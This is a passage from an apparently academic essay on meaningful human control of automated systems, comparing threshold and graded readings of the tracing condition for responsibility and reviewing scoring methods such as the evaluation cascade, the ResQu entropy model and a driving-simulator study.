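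Regulators will need a way to tell whether an overseer can properly understand a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) raises the problem of defining clear standards for effective oversight, and mentions that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), noted in December 2025 that the European technical standard on human oversight was still being developed. Article 14 is therefore good evidence that lawmakers want a test that a system can fail, but it does not set the standard for passing.

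### Applying a line to the car crash

In the invented crash with the stopped truck, the driver scored 0.3 for understanding and 0.6 for control, the test engineer 0.8 and 0.3, and the product manager 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose all three accept their own answerability, so only the threshold for understanding matters. The last column of the table adds a minimum of 0.5 for control, since Lang and colleagues require both understanding and control.

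| Line for understanding | Who has enough understanding | Who also has enough control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Driver, engineer, manager | Driver, manager |
| 0.5 | Engineer, manager | Manager |
| 0.7 | Engineer | No one |
| 0.85 | No one | No one |

If the threshold is 0.7, only the engineer satisfies the tracing condition. This result is uncomfortable because she found the fault, reported it and recommended a lower speed limit. She may be responsible without being blameworthy, but the only person who qualifies is still the one who least deserves blame. If a minimum of control is also required, no one qualifies. If the threshold is 0.85, no one has enough understanding, and the car is not under meaningful human control.

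Her attitude to her own role matters too. If she believed the release was entirely the manager's business, she would resemble the programmers in the weapons case and fail the tracing condition even with the threshold at 0.7.

The manager's position changes if the threshold applies to what people could have understood. He could have read the full test report, and he already had the data on how customers drove. With an afternoon's reading he might have reached 0.8, which would put him above the threshold for both understanding and control. This answers the worry that thresholds reward people for staying ignorant. Under Lang and colleagues' proviso about culpable ignorance, he can't escape responsibility by having read only the summary.

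### Small differences

Suppose one driver scores 0.69 for understanding and another 0.71, and both look away at the same moment with the same result. If the threshold is 0.7, only the second satisfies the understanding condition for responsibility. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in understanding could make such a large difference to responsibility.

Defenders of a threshold can point to legal ones, such as the voting age. The comparison helps to justify a sharp line in a regulation but does little to show that there is one in morality. Legislators choose a voting age because they need a workable rule, even though someone a day too young to vote may be just as wise as someone who has just turned 18. Moral responsibility, by contrast, is supposed to depend on what a person did and knew.

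A more promising reply is that the moral line is vague. No single grain turns a collection of sand into a heap, yet some collections are clearly heaps and others clearly aren't. Similarly, some people clearly understand a system well enough to answer for it, some clearly don't, and for others there may be no definite answer. A difference of 0.02 would then never decide a case by itself. Regulators could still choose a precise point within the vague region for convenience, without claiming to have discovered it.

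A vague threshold is a problem because borderline cases may be common. The general who understands four of Saxon's six points well and two vaguely is probably one. If the vague region runs from 0.4 to 0.8, it includes both the engineer and the manager, and on the threshold reading it is unclear whether either understands enough.

The threshold is less drastic when it is applied separately to each thing a person might be responsible for. The driver knew they were supposed to watch the road, so they understood enough to be responsible for looking away. They did not know that the car often misses stationary vehicles, so they might not be responsible for relying on it to detect them. However, the people injured will still want to know who is responsible for the crash, and it is not obvious how to combine the answers about its parts into an answer about the whole.

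### Where to put the line

Even a vague threshold has to fall somewhere, and a critic can ask why it should be around 0.7 rather than 0.5. Roff and Moyes concede that it is hard to specify how much is "sufficient", and they expect the choice to be political, with each party favouring the definition that suits its interests. A car company might prefer a low threshold for drivers because it could then more easily say that they understood the risks.

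The threshold is less arbitrary if it depends on the person's task. Kelp's theory of understanding takes this approach, counting people as understanding something outright when they are likely to succeed at the tasks the context calls for. A supervising driver has to notice when the car needs help. On a motorway, this requires knowing that the car may not react to a stopped vehicle, but not knowing why. A manager who approves the feature for motorways needs to know roughly how often it fails and how often drivers look away. An investigator can check these facts without first choosing a number for how much understanding is enough.

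This reply leaves some arbitrariness, because "likely to succeed" could mean nine times in ten or 999 times in 1,000, and people will disagree about which is enough. But it narrows the disagreement to how much risk is acceptable, which regulators have to decide anyway.

### Lines that rise with the stakes

The car example also suggests that any fixed threshold involves a trade-off between two problems. If the threshold is high, many harms will have nobody who understands enough to be held responsible, while if it is low, operators like the driver will qualify and become convenient people to blame.

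A natural response is to raise the threshold as the danger increases. A driver might need very little understanding of a feature that parks the car at walking speed, and much more of one that drives on a motorway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say something similar about the tracking condition, that a robot in healthcare should respond more to a person's distress than a robot in a shop should. Article 14 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". For some biometric systems, it also generally requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, which raises the number of people required as well as the standard.

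But if the understanding required for blame rose with the danger of the system, responsibility gaps would, strangely, be most common for the worst harms. A manager who half understands a parking feature would be responsible for a dented door, while one who half understands a motorway feature would not be responsible for a death.

A high threshold probably works best when applied to decisions about releasing or using a system. If nobody understands a motorway driving feature well enough, nobody should approve it, and a manager who approves it anyway can be responsible for that decision. The manager's responsibility for a resulting crash then traces back to the approval, much as a drunk driver's traces back to the decision to drink.

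This only works if the manager understood enough at the time to see that he was missing something, which takes much less than understanding the feature itself. The summary on his desk mentioned "reduced performance" with stationary objects, and anyone approving a car for the motorway could have asked how much the performance was reduced. A manager whose summary left out the problem altogether would have a much better excuse, and the question would then be whether the person who wrote the summary was responsible.

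## The graded reading: more understanding, more responsibility

On the graded reading, people can satisfy the tracing condition to different degrees, so a manager who partly understands a driving feature can be partly responsible for the crashes it causes. The researchers around Delft University of Technology who developed the condition have moved towards this reading since 2018, although they still write about "sufficient" understanding.

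### How the Delft wording changed

In their 2022 work on cars, Santoni de Sio and colleagues wrote that people are suited to control a system, and so to bear responsibility for it, "to the extent they fulfil the criterion" of tracing. They added that the exercise of meaningful human control "is not binary", and that several people can control the same system to different extents. The 2018 condition required at least one person who understands, and in 2022 they called for at least one and "ideally more". This preference fits the graded reading slightly better, since on the threshold reading a second qualified person adds little except as a backup.

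Santoni de Sio and colleagues still require a minimum: at least one person must have "sufficient technical expertise". They decline to say which degree of control makes someone a suitable target of responsibility, or how much responsibility that person then has, because both depend on further philosophical, cultural and social matters. Asking the first question assumes that there is a minimum, and asking the second assumes that there is a scale. This suggests the floor-plus-scale view, although they do not commit themselves to it.

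The phrase "to the extent" also does not settle whether responsibility comes in degrees. Someone can be more or less suitable for a job, but they either get it or they don't. In the same way, people could be more or less suitable to bear responsibility even if responsibility itself did not come in degrees.

Other Delft researchers also mix threshold and graded language. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) require a "proper moral and technical understanding" from at least one relevant person, which is close to the 2018 wording, but they also hold that people who exert more control carry more responsibility. They adopt a rule from research on human-machine systems that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority, and nobody's authority should exceed their ability. This rule is weaker than the graded reading because it only sets an upper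 limit on responsibility. In the invented crash with the stopped truck, the test engineer scored 0.3 for control, so the rule would keep her responsibility low however well she understood the fault, but an investigator could not use it to work out how responsible she actually was.

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) calls a "minimal level of control" vital and then discusses how designers can achieve a "greater degree" of it. He requires one or more "knowledgeable and capable" people but does not say how knowledgeable. In the Delft doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) asks for at least one person with "sufficient understanding" but also writes about the degree to which a system achieves meaningful human control. One of the propositions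 attached to the thesis is that nobody will ever hear a system described as "fully under meaningful human control". This fits a graded reading better than a threshold reading, unless the threshold is impossibly high.

One questionnaire even mixes the threshold and graded readings. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people drove a partly automated car in a simulator and rated, from 1 to 10, whether they had "sufficient understanding" of its behaviour. A driver who answers 6 might be fairly confident of understanding enough, or might mean that they are a little over halfway to understanding enough.

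Much of this language describes how far a system is under control, not how far a person is responsible. A regulator could say that better training brought a car under greater control without believing that anyone can be partly responsible. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, finds it unclear whether the 2018 account is "discrete or not". He adopts a continuum for his own purposes, on which scientists gain control over their methods as they meet versions of tracking and tracing more fully, but he is concerned with scientific standards, not blame. Not everyone has followed the Delft group in adopting degrees. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) both restate tracing as requiring at least one human who understands the system.

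### Three ways to grade

On the graded reading, responsibility rises with understanding, but the rate and starting point are unspecified. Let *U* be a person's score for understanding and *R* their responsibility, both from 0 to 1. In the crash with the stopped truck, *U* was 0.3 for the driver, 0.8 for the test engineer and 0.5 for the product manager. Suppose again that all three accept their own answerability, leaving control aside.

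On the proportional view, responsibility simply equals understanding:

*R* = *U*.

The driver's responsibility is then 0.3, the engineer's 0.8 and the manager's 0.5.

The floor-plus-scale view adds a minimum, *f*. If *f* is 0.4, the driver drops out. The engineer and the manager could keep their scores of 0.8 and 0.5, but this brings back a jump, because someone who scores 0.39 has no responsibility and someone who scores 0.41 has 0.41. To remove the jump, responsibility has to start from zero at the floor:

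*R* = (*U* − *f*) / (1 − *f*) for anyone at or above *f*.

The engineer's responsibility becomes (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 0.67, and the manager's becomes (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 0.17.

The banded view uses a few named levels instead of a continuous scale. Responsibility might be low if understanding is below 0.4, medium from 0.4 up to 0.7, and high from 0.7 upwards.

| Version | Driver | Test engineer | Product manager |
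|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Floor of 0.4, scores kept | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Floor of 0.4, rescaled | 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Banded | Low | High | Medium |

Rescaling gives a counterintuitive result for the manager. On the proportional view, the engineer is 1.6 times as responsible as he is. After rescaling, she is four times as responsible, although neither's understanding has changed. Lowering the floor to 0.3 would raise his responsibility from 0.17 to 0.29. Where the floor is set therefore still matters a lot to people just above it, even though responsibility doesn't jump when someone crosses it.

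Responsibility jumps at every boundary between bands. A driver who scores 0.69 has medium responsibility and one who scores 0.71 has high responsibility, but that is a smaller difference than if the first had none. Criminal law uses similar bands when it distinguishes negligence from recklessness.

All of these versions rank the engineer highest, although she least deserves blame, so a score for understanding can't be a measure of blameworthiness.

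The graded reading also has to deal with people who understand the system but not their own answerability. In the 2018 weapons case, suppose the programmers score 0.9 for understanding the weapon and 0.1 for understanding their own answerability, while the commanders score 0.3 and 0.9. Since one person needs both kinds of understanding, it seems reasonable to let the lower score limit each person's responsibility. The programmers' responsibility is then 0.1 and the commanders' is 0.3. On the proportional view somebody is slightly responsible, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought there was arguably a responsibility gap. A floor of 0.4 would produce that gap, because both groups fall below it.

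### Reasons to prefer degrees

Grading can avoid the threshold reading's problem with small differences in understanding. The drivers who scored 0.69 and 0.71 differ in responsibility by only 0.02 on the proportional view, and by about 0.03 on the rescaled version. Bands and an unrescaled floor do not have this advantage.

The argument from continuity doesn't show that responsibility rises in a straight line. A rule that sets responsibility equal to the square of understanding is also continuous, and it would give the driver 0.09, the engineer 0.64 and the manager 0.25. People who agree on every fact about the crash and accept that responsibility is continuous could still disagree about whether the driver's responsibility was minor or negligible.

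Grading also fits how people ordinarily treat excuses. Suppose a dealer told one driver that the car often misses stopped vehicles, and gave another only a general warning to stay alert. Both look away and hit a truck. Most people would probably go easier on the second driver without excusing them entirely. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, start from the observation that people ordinarily think responsibility comes in degrees. However, a defender of the threshold reading can accept the judgment about the two drivers by saying that both are responsible but the second deserves less blame. The judgment may therefore support grading blame rather than responsibility.

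Training provides a more practical argument for the graded reading. A regulator who checks only whether drivers meet a threshold has no reason to prefer a company whose training brings them close to it over one that provides no training. Calvert describes training and experience as ways for users to become increasingly capable of exerting control, and it would be odd to ignore that progress until they reached the threshold.

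But if learning more makes people more responsible, anyone worried about blame has a reason to learn less. On the proportional view, the product manager may bear 0.3 less responsibility because he read only the summary of the test report.

This problem does not favour either reading, because scoring what people were in a position to understand fixes it for both.

### Slightly responsible for everything

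On the proportional view, nearly everyone who had anything to do with the car is responsible for the crash. A salesperson who knew that it sometimes brakes late might score 0.1, and so might hundreds of programmers, suppliers and officials. The tracing condition limits responsibility to people involved in a system's design or use, but for a car that is still a great many people. It excludes bystanders, such as a journalist who reviewed the car, even if they understand its faults better than the driver does.

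Counting all these people as responsible does not lower the scores of those most responsible, because the scores are not shares of a total. If 200 programmers have 0.1 each, the manager still has 0.5. In practice, people may treat the scores as shares anyway. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that when an AI system interacts with many users, responsibility can become so diffuse that no one feels morally engaged. Similarly, a manager who learns that 200 others were also responsible will probably feel better about their own part.

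Calling 200 people responsible is less absurd than it might seem, since people are used to the idea of playing a minor part in something. But calling everyone on the payroll responsible does little to help the injured person's family, who want to know whom to hold to account.

A low floor deals with most of this. With a floor of 0.2, the salesperson and the programmers bear no responsibility, and the driver's rescaled score is about 0.13. That seems roughly right for someone who knew the car had faults and had to keep watching, but didn't know about this fault. The driver could still become a moral crumple zone, though. A higher floor would protect the driver better, but it would also excuse people who understood quite a lot.

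### More precision than anyone can measure

Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that ethical notions such as responsibility "are not meant to be quantified" and will always be partly qualitative. Yet they describe a method, the evaluation cascade, that scores people on a six-point scale. Nobody could seriously defend the claim that the manager's responsibility is 0.17 and not 0.2, and an investigator who sees such a number may mistake a hard moral judgment for a calculation.

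The graded reading needs only comparisons, not numbers. One such comparison is that the manager understood more than the driver and is to that extent more responsible. Every formula on which responsibility always rises with understanding ranks people in the same order, so an investigator who relies on the order does not have to choose a formula. The engineer and the manager may have no clear ranking. In that case, on the graded reading, both were more responsible than the driver, but neither is ranked above the other.

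The versions also differ in how sensitive they are to measurement error. If each person's score could be wrong by 0.08 in either direction, the manager's true score is somewhere between 0.42 and 0.58. On the proportional view, his responsibility has the same range. On the rescaled version with a floor of 0.4, it could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3, so a modest error could change whether he counts as barely or substantially responsible.

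The same error affects the banded view least, because all three people stay in the bands they started in. This is partly luck, since the error could move someone who scored 0.69 into a different band. But an investigator who calls the manager's responsibility medium is claiming about as much as the evidence can support, so the banded view is the most sensible of the three views for anyone who has to write a report.

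### Token understanding

If a little understanding brings a little responsibility, firms may decide that a little understanding is enough. A carmaker could give its test drivers a half-hour course, name them as the responsible humans, and point out that the course improved their understanding. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a similar failure in hiring. A manager has the final say over which applicants get a job but signs off on an AI system's recommendations without taking any real part in the assessment.

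This may happen even if firms don't intend it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a focus group with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that drivers properly understand the assistance features in their cars. If improving that understanding is no one's job, drivers will tend to understand only as much as they learn from the sales brochure.

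A threshold doesn't prevent token understanding either, because a firm can train people to pass the test. The Tesla drivers in the interviews Suryana analysed knew they had to stay alert, and he describes them as "formally satisfying" that part of the tracing condition. Their actual alertness depended on the situation and the software they were using. They generally felt more prepared to intervene with the newer test software than with the older Autopilot, which they trusted more. Some admitted putting a weight on the steering wheel so the car would register a hand. All the drivers, including these, would have passed a test of whether they knew the rule.

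A graded assessment could at least record that such drivers did poorly. But a poor score has no effect unless somebody is required to act on it, and the graded reading includes no rule about who that is. The obvious remedy is to require a minimum level of understanding before a firm releases or uses a system, and to grade responsibility only after something goes wrong.

The minimum would also have to apply to the people who do the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about control over AI systems that write software. A company that makes someone responsible in name while control lies elsewhere "preserves the gap by design". The paper recommends testing a person's powers from the account they actually use, because a demonstration from an administrator's account proves very little. The equivalent for understanding would be to show an ordinary driver a simulated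 motorway with a truck stopped in the lane and ask what the car is about to do.

### Whether the two readings conflict

Requiring a minimum level of understanding before release and grading responsibility afterwards combines a threshold with a scale. This is consistent if the two are used for different decisions. A regulator has to either approve a release or refuse it, so a threshold fits. An investigator has to decide how to treat several people who all contributed to a crash, and a threshold is little help in telling them apart if they all met it.

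Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as something a person either has or lacks, and blameworthiness as something that comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson disagree, and think that people who meet the minimum for responsibility can be more or less responsible as well as more or less blameworthy.

Suppose the threshold is 0.4. On Fischer and Ravizza's division, the engineer and the manager are both responsible, without qualification. The manager may deserve considerable blame, because he could have delayed the release, while the engineer may deserve little or none. This describes the engineer more naturally than calling her 0.8 responsible and then explaining that no criticism is intended.

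Above the threshold, the disagreement between the two readings may be partly verbal. One investigator might call the manager responsible but less blameworthy because he knew of the fault only in outline, while another might call him less responsible, and both could recommend the same treatment. The difference is easier to see when there is nothing to praise or blame. Suppose two programmers approve a change that makes cars stop slightly further back at traffic lights, and only one of them clearly understands what it will do. If blame comes in degrees but responsibility does not, they are equally responsible. That sounds slightly wrong, but it is hard to think of anything that depends on whether they are.

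Some kinds of responsibility seem to vary with understanding independently of blame. Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish culpability from moral accountability, which is the capacity to understand a system's behaviour and explain it to others. The engineer is the best person to explain to the injured person why the car did not brake. The manager could give a vague explanation, and the driver could hardly give one at all. The engineer's high score is a sensible measure of her moral accountability, even though she may be the least culpable of the three.

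The two readings conflict below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, the driver is not responsible for the crash and so cannot deserve any blame for it. On the proportional view, the driver has a responsibility of 0.3 and may deserve some blame. Letting blame come in degrees instead of responsibility does not resolve the conflict, because on Fischer and Ravizza's account a person has to be responsible before the question of blame arises. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would resolve the conflict over the driver but not over the salesperson.

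## Methods that score human control and understanding

The driver in the stopped-truck crash falls below a threshold of 0.4 only because the example gives them a score of 0.3. An investigator of a real crash would need a way to determine such a score, whichever reading of the tracing condition they accepted.

### The evaluation cascade

Of the methods that researchers have proposed, the evaluation cascade comes closest to scoring the tracing condition itself. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, an assessor considers the people who might control a system, such as its drivers and designers, and rates each of them on four aspects:

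- operational control, which means physically operating the vehicle
- human involvement
- the person's ability to understand and use the system
- the person's ability to understand their own moral responsibility for it

The ratings are subjective and use a six-point scale, presumably 0 to 5, since the published results are out of 5. Santoni de Sio and colleagues present the cascade as a compressed concept that engineers and policy-makers can refine.

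For each aspect, the assessor takes the highest rating among all the people, on the grounds that one person who performs perfectly may be enough to guarantee control. The assessor then works down the list. At each aspect, they compare the highest rating with the result so far and keep whichever is lower. If *m*₁ to *m*₄ are the highest ratings for the four aspects, the results are

*c*₁ = *m*₁, and then *c*ₖ = min(*c*ₖ₋₁, *m*ₖ) for each later aspect.

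The last result, *c*₄, is the system's score for the tracing condition. It is always the lowest of the four highest ratings, so the order of the aspects affects where the score drops but not its final value.

The published case is a car that either a person or the automated system can drive.

| Aspect | Published score | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 5 | 5 |
| Human involvement | 4 | 4 |
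| Understanding of the system | 2 | 2 |
| Understanding of one's moral role | 2 | 2 |

The car therefore scores 2 out of 5. It was fairly easy to establish who or what was driving, but much harder to find a person who understood both the car's effects in practice and their own responsibility for them.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues give the 5 and the 4 as scores for the automated system, which is odd because the method compares people. But counting only people would cause a problem for truck platoons, in which each truck automatically follows the one in front. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) point out in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* that the drivers behind the leader have little or no operational control. If nobody drove the leading truck either, the highest human rating for operational control would be 0. The final score would then also be 0, however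 well the designers understood the platoon. That would contradict the 2018 account, on which people can have meaningful control of a system without steering it. Counting the machine's own operation avoids this problem, but then we learn very little about people from the rating for operational control.

The 2 for moral role is also hard to interpret because it could be either a result or a rating. A result cannot rise again once it has fallen to 2, so if the figure is a result, somebody may have understood their moral role perfectly despite the 2. A designer who wanted to improve the car would need the original ratings to know whether moral awareness was a problem.

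The cascade's origin is unclear. Santoni de Sio and colleagues credit it to Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, but that article uses yes-or-no answers, not scores. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019) may instead have introduced it in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, where they suggest a way to put meaningful human control into practice and apply it to four examples.

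### A high score without a qualified person

The yes-or-no answers in the 2020 article are a useful check on the cascade. Calvert and colleagues examined three crashes: a Tesla that hit a truck's trailer in Florida in 2016, the Uber test car in Arizona, and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California in 2018. The drivers should have known that people might hold them responsible. But research on attention suggests that people are bad at monitoring a machine that does most of a task, so Calvert and colleagues doubted that the drivers could appreciate how well they or the cars would react. The manufacturers knew the cars' limits and stated them, but used disclaimers to shield themselves from blame. Calvert and colleagues answered "no" for both the drivers and the designers, and concluded there was a gap in control.

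The programmers and the commanders in the 2018 weapons case were split in the same way, and the cascade can give such a case a high score. Suppose an assessor gives the two groups these ratings, which are invented:

| Aspect | Programmers | Commanders | Highest | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Human involvement | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Understanding of the system | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
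| Understanding of one's moral role | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The weapon scores 4 out of 5, better than the published car, even though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the weapon to illustrate a failure of tracing.

The mistake is to pick the highest ratings before checking whether they belong to the same person. With *U* for understanding of the system and *A* for understanding of one's own answerability, as before, the cascade calculates

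min(highest *U*, highest *A*) = min(4, 4) = 4.

Since one person has to meet both clauses of the tracing condition, an assessor should take the lower rating for each person first, and only then look for the best person:

highest of min(*U*, *A*) = highest of (1, 1) = 1.

The cascade's answer is never the lower of the two, because no one's own ratings can exceed the group's highest. It can therefore miss a split in knowledge, as it does here, but cannot indicate one that does not exist.

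Santoni de Sio and colleagues may have intended the stricter calculation. They describe the third aspect as the ability of "that agent" to understand the system, which suggests that the assessor has already picked one person. But their rule for combining the ratings takes the highest score "from all human agents", which allows a different person for each aspect.

The programmers and commanders together know everything they need to know, but this would justify the 4 only if they had talked to each other. If the programmers had properly explained the weapon's limits, the commanders' own rating for understanding would no longer be 1.

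The same arithmetic can give the car too high a score in the stopped-truck crash. The test engineer has the highest score for understanding, 0.8, and the product manager has the highest for control, 0.7. Combining these as the cascade does gives 0.7, but the highest score any one person reaches on both is the product manager's 0.5.

### What a minimum of ranks means

The numbers in the cascade are ranks. A person who scores 4 for understanding understands more than a person who scores 2, but not necessarily twice as much, and the step from 2 to 3 may be much bigger than the step from 3 to 4.

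Taking the lowest score is safer than taking an average, because the lowest score depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the steps between them. The published car's scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2 average 3.25, slightly better than an imaginary car that scores 3 on every aspect. But if the step between 2 and 3 is unusually large, so that each 2 should count as a 1, the published car's average falls to 2.75 and the imaginary car becomes the better one. Taking the lowest score ranks the imaginary car higher in both cases.

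Taking the minimum as the final score requires the assessor to compare ranks across aspects, which is harder than comparing them within one. If the highest ratings are 3 for understanding and 2 for moral role, the final score is 2. A more generous assessor might give the same moral attitude a 4, and the final score would then be 3, set by understanding. To avoid this, the people using the cascade would have to agree on what a 3 means for each aspect, perhaps by describing an example.

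A final score of 2 means that the weakest aspect got a 2, not that people have 40 per cent of full control or half as much as they would with a 4. A car rated 5, 5, 5 and 2 gets the same score as a car with four 2s, although the first car needs improvement in only one aspect. This may be acceptable for the tracing condition, since being an excellent engineer doesn't make up for being entirely unaware of one's own responsibility. But a regulator who compares cars would do better to look at all four ratings.

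Researchers have also tried to replace ratings with equations. According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, Calvert and Mecacci simulated a highly automated car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist while balancing safety against arriving on time. They had to make assumptions about several human factors, including how drivers learn, and leave out some influences, such as the effect of a society's values on which risks it accepts.

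### An entropy ratio for the operator's influence

An operator may have the final say over a machine and still hardly affect what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this influence with entropy, which information theory uses for the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. If an outcome *Z* takes each value *z* with probability *p*(*z*), its entropy is

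*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*).

A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, which falls to 0 if one option is certain.

Douer and Meyer define the human's responsibility for the system's output as

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* / *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*).

*Z* is the action that the human and the machine together carry out. *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the machine's measurements, *Y*ₐ is its analysis of them, and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. The slash inside the brackets means "given", so the numerator is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains when all these machine variables are known. Douer and Meyer attribute all this uncertainty to the human because they assume that nothing else in the system adds noise. The ratio is 0 if the machine variables fully determine the action and 1 if the action is independent of them.

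As an invented example, suppose a weapon system labels half of the objects it detects as targets, and an operator decides whether to fire at each one. Whatever the label is, she follows it nine times out of ten. Overall she fires at half of the objects, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the label, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so her score is 0.47. It would be about 0.08 if she followed the label 99 times out of 100. The score is not the share of decisions that she changes, since she goes against the label in only one case in ten.

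Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon whose operator and automated module each examine different evidence about a possible target. The operator's score falls as the module gets better at telling targets from other objects, because a sensible operator relies on it more. In one set of calculations, where a fifth of the objects are targets, the operator's score drops below 20 per cent once the module is more than twice as good as she is, and close to 0 once it is more than three times as good. If the two are equally accurate, her score is 40 to 60 per cent when both are good and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor.

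Disagreement about values can raise the score again. If the operator needs much stronger evidence before firing than the designers thought necessary, she will rely less on the module, even if it is more accurate than she is. In one comparison with a module three times as good as the operator, this kind of disagreement raised her score from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

These results give quantitative support to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's point that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. Douer and Meyer also found that, ignoring time pressure, it may make no difference whether the operator must approve each shot or can only stop it, because she has the same information either way. They hope the measure will expose systems in which an operator bears legal responsibility for outcomes she barely affects. This seems to be its best use, since a very low score is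 a good reason to look beyond the operator before blaming her.

The score is a poor guide to understanding, though. Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility, which they distinguish from a person's assigned duties and from legal and moral responsibility. When they applied the model to weapons, they assumed that the operator was rational and already knew how capable the module was, so the score did not measure her understanding.

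A person's score can rise as their understanding falls. An operator who wrongly believes that an excellent module is unreliable will follow it less often, so her own judgement will determine more of the outcome. An irrational operator who ignored the label and tossed a coin would score 1, while one who always did the opposite of what the module recommended would score 0, because anyone who knew the label could predict her decision perfectly.

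The model also averages over many decisions, so it does not measure how much the operator contributed to a particular strike. It assumes that the system's behaviour stays statistically the same over time, which is not true of the learning machines that worried Matthias. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at intervals to see whether it stabilises.

### How drivers felt and how they drove

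The simulator study by George and colleagues compared drivers' own ratings with their behaviour. The 24 participants, students and researchers aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push against their hands. They had to overtake slower vehicles on a two-lane rural road while avoiding oncoming traffic. Their speed was fixed at 50 kilometres an hour, and they had no control of the pedals. Each trial took less than two minutes.

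After one trial of manual driving, each participant drove four trials in each of two automated modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time, and the driver could feel the automation's force. In traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually resumed after they let go. In all eight automated trials, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning and would have hit it if the driver had not intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system might misdetect objects and that they needed to step in when it was unsafe.

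After each automated trial, the drivers gave seven ratings from 1 to 10. They rated whether they had sufficient control, whether they understood the car, whether it understood them, and whether they and the car were working together. They also rated how responsible and safe they felt, and how much they trusted the car. The researchers recorded reaction times, steering force, how often the driver took over, how close the car came to a collision, and several other aspects of the driving.

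People drove better with shared control. They reacted faster, used less peak force, took over more often and left more time before a possible collision. They also seemed to feel more in control and to understand the car better, although George and colleagues treat the ratings comparison as exploratory.

The links between ratings and behaviour were much weaker. Only one of the 15 that George and colleagues had predicted held: the more the driver and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. One other link was statistically significant, but it ran opposite to the prediction, with drivers who reacted more slowly feeling more in control. George and colleagues suggest that late reactions require bigger corrections, which may feel more like control. Complacency is a less convincing explanation, because drivers in shared control both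 felt more in control and reacted faster. After a standard correction for 15 tests, the steering conflict result would still be significant but the reaction time result would not, so the reaction time result may be due to chance.

The drivers' sense of understanding the car was not reliably linked to either of the behaviours that George and colleagues had expected to go with it, though with only 24 people, the study could easily have missed modest effects. The ratings also have a more basic weakness, because a driver who wrongly believes that the car notices every motorcycle could sincerely report understanding it very well. The drivers' feeling of being understood by the car was not evidence that it understood them, since it followed a path recorded in advance and couldn't adapt to anyone.

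Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes. Telling people that they were responsible seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, even when the car made it harder for them to act on that responsibility. This is some evidence that the drivers recognised their own answerability, as clause (b) of the tracing condition requires, but it is little evidence about clause (a). George and colleagues warn that drivers can feel in control without having much ability to affect what happens.

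Several drivers felt more responsible in dangerous situations and less responsible on quiet, straight roads. In a proposition attached to the thesis, Suryana goes further and claims that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, drivers may feel less responsible in safer cars, and a designer trying to maximise their sense of responsibility would have a reason to make driving more alarming.

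### Choosing a pass mark

Suppose the maker of the car in the stopped-truck crash had used all three methods, and the car scored 2 out of 5 on the cascade, the average driver scored 0.47 on the ResQu model, and drivers rated their own understanding at 7 out of 10. An investigator would still not know whether this driver deserved blame for this crash, because the cascade score describes the whole system, the ResQu score is an average over many decisions, and the ratings record how well drivers feel they understand the car. Even a perfectly accurate score for the driver's understanding at that moment would need a cut-off, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues decline to set.

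Researchers could look for a cut-off by scoring many past crashes and finding the level at which most people blame the driver. This cut-off would be based on people's opinions about blame, so it would reflect their mistakes, including the readiness to blame the nearest operator that Elish describes.

A pass mark for releasing a car is easier to defend than one for blaming a driver. A regulator who requires a score of 4 can later check whether cars that scored 4 crash less often than cars that scored 3, and change the requirement if they don't. Nobody can check a pass mark for blame this way, because nothing that happens after a crash will show whether the driver deserved blame.

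## How degrees of control and understanding translate into degrees of blame

A rule that turns scores for control and understanding into degrees of blame needs an argument to support it. Coates and Swenson offer the most relevant one because they build on guidance control, the account that the tracing condition also comes from. They ask why one person can deserve more blame than another when both have enough control to be responsible.

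### Marcia and Thomas

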